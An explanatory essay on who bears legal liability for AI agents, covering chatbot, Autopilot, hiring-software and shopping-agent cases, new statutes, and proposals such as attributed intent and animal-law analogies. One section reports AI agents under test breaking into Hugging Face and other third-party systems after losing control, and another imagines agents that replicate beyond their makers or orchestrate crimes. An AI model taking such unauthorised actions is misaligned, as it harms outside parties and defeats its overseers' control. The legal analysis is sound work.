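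| Liability of a principal for an agent | Someone acted for the defendant, within the authority the defendant gave, and did wrong | Software has no duties of its own to breach |
| Contract | The defendant made a binding promise and broke it, causing loss | The people affected usually have no contract with anyone |

In principle, product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. In many American states, though, proving that a design was defective comes close to proving that a careful maker would have chosen a different one.

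Principals can be liable for what their agents do, but this area of law counts only people and organisations as agents. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a survey by the law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This makes it harder for companies to avoid responsibility. An employer can sometimes refuse to pay for what an employee did on business of his own, but a company can't use that defence for a tool. Most American states also have a statute that lets software make a binding contract that no human has reviewed. If the housing agent booked forty hotel rooms by mistake, the city would probably have to pay for them.

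None of the four grounds fits the mother's case well. She has no contract with the city or the vendor. Losing a place on a list is neither an injury nor damage to property, and courts are reluctant to make public bodies pay compensation for careless decisions about benefits. In many countries she could instead ask a court to cancel the refusal and order the city to reconsider. She wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but she would rarely get any money.

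### How courts have applied these grounds

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Another page of the site said they couldn't. When Moffatt sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

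The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easy because the airline knew its own policy and had set up the chatbot to tell customers about it. In a commentary published by Mondaq, lawyers at the firm Jones Walker call the case a straightforward consumer dispute that shows how hard it is for an organisation to distance itself from a chatbot it deploys.

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a stop sign and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for, and that Tesla hadn't warned drivers adequately. Tesla blamed the driver, George McGee, who had been reaching for a dropped phone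 and had his foot on the accelerator.

In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, while the Tesla jury could hold both the driver and the company responsible. But their shares of the blame had to add up to 100%, so each percentage point assigned to the driver reduced the compensation Tesla owed. The punitive damages are less subject to this problem because they depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved.

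In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that more than a hundred employers rejected him after he applied through Workday's hiring software. One rejection arrived before two in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, and in July 2024 a federal judge in California accepted that a vendor could count as an employer's agent under discrimination law if the employer had given it the job of screening candidates. The agent here is the company, not its software. The judge's reasoning is close to the distinction between sorting applications in a spreadsheet and delegating the choice of candidates.

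Mobley can also rely on a rule against practices that disadvantage a protected group without good reason, which doesn't require him to show that the software or its makers intended to discriminate. In May 2025 the judge let him proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. These rulings didn't find that Workday had discriminated, and in November 2026 Dickinson Wright still described the case as one the court had allowed to go forward.

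### Who visits the shop

The August 2026 ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity depended on who the law treats as performing an AI agent's actions. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's shop. When the assistant kept shopping there, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

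Amazon argued that the assistant chooses its own steps and that Perplexity's servers direct it, and that its visits are therefore Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a user's address at the checkout, and said that any intention behind a purchase belongs to the user.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that Amazon was unlikely to win, and the court lifted the order against Perplexity. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and Perplexity's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore treated the user as the person accessing Amazon's computers, since the user's browser communicates with them and Perplexity's servers never do so directly. The judges also followed the principle that courts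 should read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly, and they worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into accomplices.

When a user asks for the cheapest batteries, the user chooses the goal and Perplexity's servers choose most of the steps. The court could have described the facts that way, but it gave more weight to which computer contacted Amazon. A similar product that ran the browser on the company's own servers might therefore lead to a different result. The judges left that possibility open, and said they weren't deciding whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant in other kinds of case, such as negligence. Amazon can still set conditions for its customers in its terms of service.

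In August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The lawsuit continues. At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the district judge to dismiss an amended version, but she indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

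### Statutes that name someone beforehand

Legislatures can decide in advance who has to answer for a system if something goes wrong, without deciding what the system is.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. If the housing office were in California, neither the vendor nor the city could defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to put incomplete files last.

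The statute changes less than this suggests. According to the commentary on Mondaq, the statute doesn't create strict liability, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The vendor could still argue that no careful company would have foreseen the agent's behaviour. This is close to the argument that the statute bars, but it depends on the company's conduct. The vendor could no longer defend itself just by pointing to the machine's independence, and would have to explain what it tested and what it knew.

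Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can legally drive itself in Great Britain only if the government has authorised it and a company has accepted responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. She still has duties unrelated to steering, such as having insurance, and she must take over when the car gives a valid signal to do so. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can investigate and fine the company. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information. Under a separate 2018 Act, the insurer compensates anyone the car injures and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

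This arrangement works because one company has applied for each authorisation, so investigators don't need to search a long chain of contributors for someone to question. The protection for users applies only if the car is safe without anybody watching it, so it would not cover a test driver whose job is to watch the road. The government has said it aims to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

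The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new rules, which will cover products that reach the market after that date. When courts decide whether a system is defective, they must take into account its ability to go on learning after its release, and a manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce. The manufacturer therefore can't escape liability simply because the system learned the behaviour after leaving the factory, which was the manufacturer's excuse in Matthias's example of the lift.

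The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

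Under these rules, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A passenger whose car misread a junction could claim, but the mother could do so only if the winter had made her ill. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have done more for people like her. It covered claims based on fault, including claims about discrimination, and in some cases would have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and then withdrew the proposal. Such claims now depend on each country's own rules of proof.

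### When agents under test break into other people's systems

In July 2026, about 700 of the agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. This is a much harder case than a chatbot's bad advice, because the law that most directly covers break-ins requires proof of what somebody knew or intended.

Dickinson Wright reports that, besides Hugging Face, agents reached an Australian government website containing health information, and that OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties". In May, an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software, forced it to stop accepting new accounts. Independent researchers linked that attack to OpenAI's agents, and the company says it is investigating. According to California's complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*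 (2026), OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and nobody has confirmed that each was an attack. BusinessToday's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* notes that Anthropic and Google disclosed similar incidents.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach the most severe activity of its kind that it had found from its models, and attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". In August, OpenAI wrote that without proper safeguards, capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That may well be accurate, but such actions fall into a gap in the law, because hacking statutes punish people who intended to break in.

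The federal statute requires intentional access, and California's requires that the defendant knowingly accessed a computer without permission, or caused someone or something else to do so. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to attack targets inside the test, but nothing public suggests they wanted an attack on Hugging Face. A court can attribute employees' knowledge to their company, but perhaps no employee knew of this attack while it was under way.

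Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's hacking law in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the nonprofit relies on AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents, and not the company, did the hacking. That may remove one defense, but the nonprofit must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Its best evidence may concern the period before the breach. It alleges that OpenAI switched off safeguards for the test and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. If so, OpenAI knew it was running dangerous agents with fewer restraints, which is strong evidence of carelessness and perhaps of recklessness, but neither amounts to knowing about the break-in.

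The appeal ruling about Perplexity partly helps the nonprofit. If an AI agent is a tool, and whoever uses the tool is the person accessing the computer, then OpenAI was the user here, since no customer gave the instructions. But Perplexity's customers had asked for the shopping that Amazon objected to, while OpenAI says nobody asked for this attack.

The nonprofit also has to show it is entitled to sue. Hugging Face, the obvious victim, isn't a party. California's hacking law gives the right to bring a private claim to the owners of the affected computers and data, so the nonprofit is using the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general. The nonprofit says it had to divert resources from its normal work to explain the incident to regulators and the public, according to the ABC News report *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging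 Face* in The Pulse of NH. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in a 2023 case about a medical association, so the argument isn't hopeless. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Public authorities can sue on grounds that avoid some of these problems. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance is an interference with the rights of a community or a large number of people. To win on nuisance, the state can argue that testing dangerous agents without adequate safeguards was unreasonable, and it doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to break in. Chris Painter, the president of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told a Senate subcommittee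 hearing on 30 September that agents often work too fast for detailed human supervision (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). That reply could hurt OpenAI in court, because a careful laboratory would plan for a problem that every major laboratory knows about. No court has ruled on these claims.

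The penalties may be small for a company of OpenAI's size. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted the 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the total would be $44 million. The safeguards the state wants the court to order, and any profits the company has to give up, are likely to matter more.

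### Rewriting the requirement of intent

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October to deal with the problem of intent. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking would come under the federal hacking law. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and the developer failed to provide reasonable safeguards.

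The rule for developers would shift attention from the break-in to what the developer did beforehand to guard against it. In a case like Hugging Face, prosecutors would find it easy to prove that the company had reason to know its agent might be able to hack, because the company was testing that ability. The argument would then be about which safeguards were reasonable. The rule for operators is less clear, at least in this summary, because it seems to make the agent the reckless party. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and courts would have to decide whose awareness counts.

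"Had reason to know" is also a low standard for a crime. It is close to negligence, and criminal law usually requires more than that for a prison sentence. The standard would be easier to defend if it applied only to compensation, and only executives who actually knew could go to prison.

Senator Josh Hawley told the hearing that companies that make faulty products have to pay for the harm they cause, and that AI agents are products too. But a bill that excuses developers with reasonable safeguards is milder than product liability, since a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Another of his bills, the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin, would class AI systems as products, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

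Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators have introduced the agent bill. It hadn't become law when Dickinson Wright described it in November. Its prospects are uncertain because Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

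### Attributing intent without a person

Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, think courts already have most of what they need. Courts infer people's intentions from their conduct, and they attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay argue that courts could also treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or organisations behind it. The AI would be "the means of attribution, not its target", as they put it in a sentence quoted on Mondaq, and wouldn't become a legal person.

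They propose five factors for deciding when to treat conduct as intentional:

- how far the system's actions went beyond what a human directed
- whether it persisted towards a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct
- whether it worked in a high-risk setting or with vulnerable people

The Hugging Face agents would score highly on the first two. The housing agent scores highly on the last but very low on persistence, because it meets no resistance when it ranks a file.

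The main objection concerns the first factor. The further a system departs from its instructions, the more readily a court would treat its conduct as intentional, but the departure is also a reason to doubt that any human intended it. When courts attribute an intention to a company, they can usually find an employee who had it. With an AI agent, they might attribute to OpenAI an intention that nobody at OpenAI had. This seems acceptable when the only issue is who pays, although a rule of strict liability would settle that more directly. It is much harder to accept in a criminal case, where the verdict is supposed to be true of the defendant.

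The factors also don't determine which of several companies should bear the attributed intention. If the model company, the vendor and the city all contributed to the housing agent's behaviour, a judge would need another principle to choose between them.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, ties criminal responsibility to what people knew. He imagines an AI agent that hires people online to carry out separate parts of a crime without telling them the overall plan. The workers may therefore be innocent, the user may have asked for something legal, and the agent has no guilty mind. He would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would require intent for a separate offence of getting round an AI system's safeguards. This would close some gaps, but the line between the two offences would keep moving, because each published incident turns another risk into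 common knowledge.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have looked to medieval English animal law for a model. As Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains, their scheme sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them.

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
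|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. Mostly tolerated |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients. Closer regulation, with a liable owner | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents after their makers lose control. Kept away from anything dangerous |

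The analogy is useful because a court can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without deciding whether the dog is a moral agent. Weinstock also suggests digital "dog tags" that would identify each dangerous agent's owner and permissions. If an agent attacked someone's computers, the victim would know whom to contact.

The weakness is that a system's category can change overnight. Breeders need many generations to make a dog more dangerous, but a city can give an advice chatbot new permissions and have it assign emergency housing. Regulators would have to classify each deployment and reclassify it whenever somebody changed the model or its tools. The people with the most to hide would also be the least likely to tag their agents.

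Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face breach as a version of the wolf scenario, which seems wrong. The agents were out of control for a time, but we now know whose they were. They were closer to escaped pit bulls, and we usually still hold the owner responsible when a dog escapes.

### Making the machine a legal person

A legislature could also make the AI system itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", so that they could be responsible for the damage they cause. Many experts in robotics and law objected, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

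The best argument for giving AI agents legal personhood is the comparison with companies, which can own property, make contracts and be sued. Weinstock would consider a similar status for agents that nobody can trace to a human. A victim could then at least claim against the agent's own money or an insurance fund.

The main objection to making an AI agent a legal person is that it may not have enough money to compensate the people it harms. Suppose the vendor registers the housing agent as a legal person and gives it $50,000. If the agent causes $400,000 of harm, the families can recover an eighth of their losses and the vendor keeps its profits. Compulsory insurance would solve this, but a legislature can require the vendor to insure the agent without making the agent a person. Fining the agent would also achieve little unless its designers had built it to avoid fines. Krook finds holding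 AI agents responsible for crimes unsatisfying on practical grounds, and Gervais and Nay call personhood "a blunt instrument".

The only case in which legal personality might help victims is that of an agent with no traceable owner, since there is nobody else to sue. Even then, it would help only if the agent had assets that a court could reach. An industry-funded compensation fund, which Weinstock also proposes, would help victims even if the agent had no such assets.

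### Contracts that pass the bill to the customer

Legislators are trying to make developers liable, but some developers are using contracts to shift that liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Such a clause can't take away the rights of people who never signed it. If a self-driving delivery van injures a cyclist, she can still sue the company that wrote its software, whatever that company agreed with the delivery firm. But the clause can determine who ends up paying. Suppose a court orders the software company to pay her $210,000 and the delivery firm $90,000. If the delivery firm has promised to reimburse the software company for all claims, the delivery firm will pay the whole $300,000, although the court found it only 30% responsible.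 The revised EU directive stops manufacturers from limiting their liability to the injured person by contract, but businesses can still divide the cost among themselves.

This can leave the customer worse off than having no protection at all. AB 316 prevents a business that uses an AI system from blaming the system's autonomy, and the business's contract may prevent it from recovering anything from the developer, which is often the only party able to correct the model. A large bank can negotiate better terms or buy insurance, but a small city probably has to accept the standard ones. The city should at least insist on access to the vendor's logs and test results, because without them it may be unable to prove that somebody else was responsible for a fault it has to pay for.
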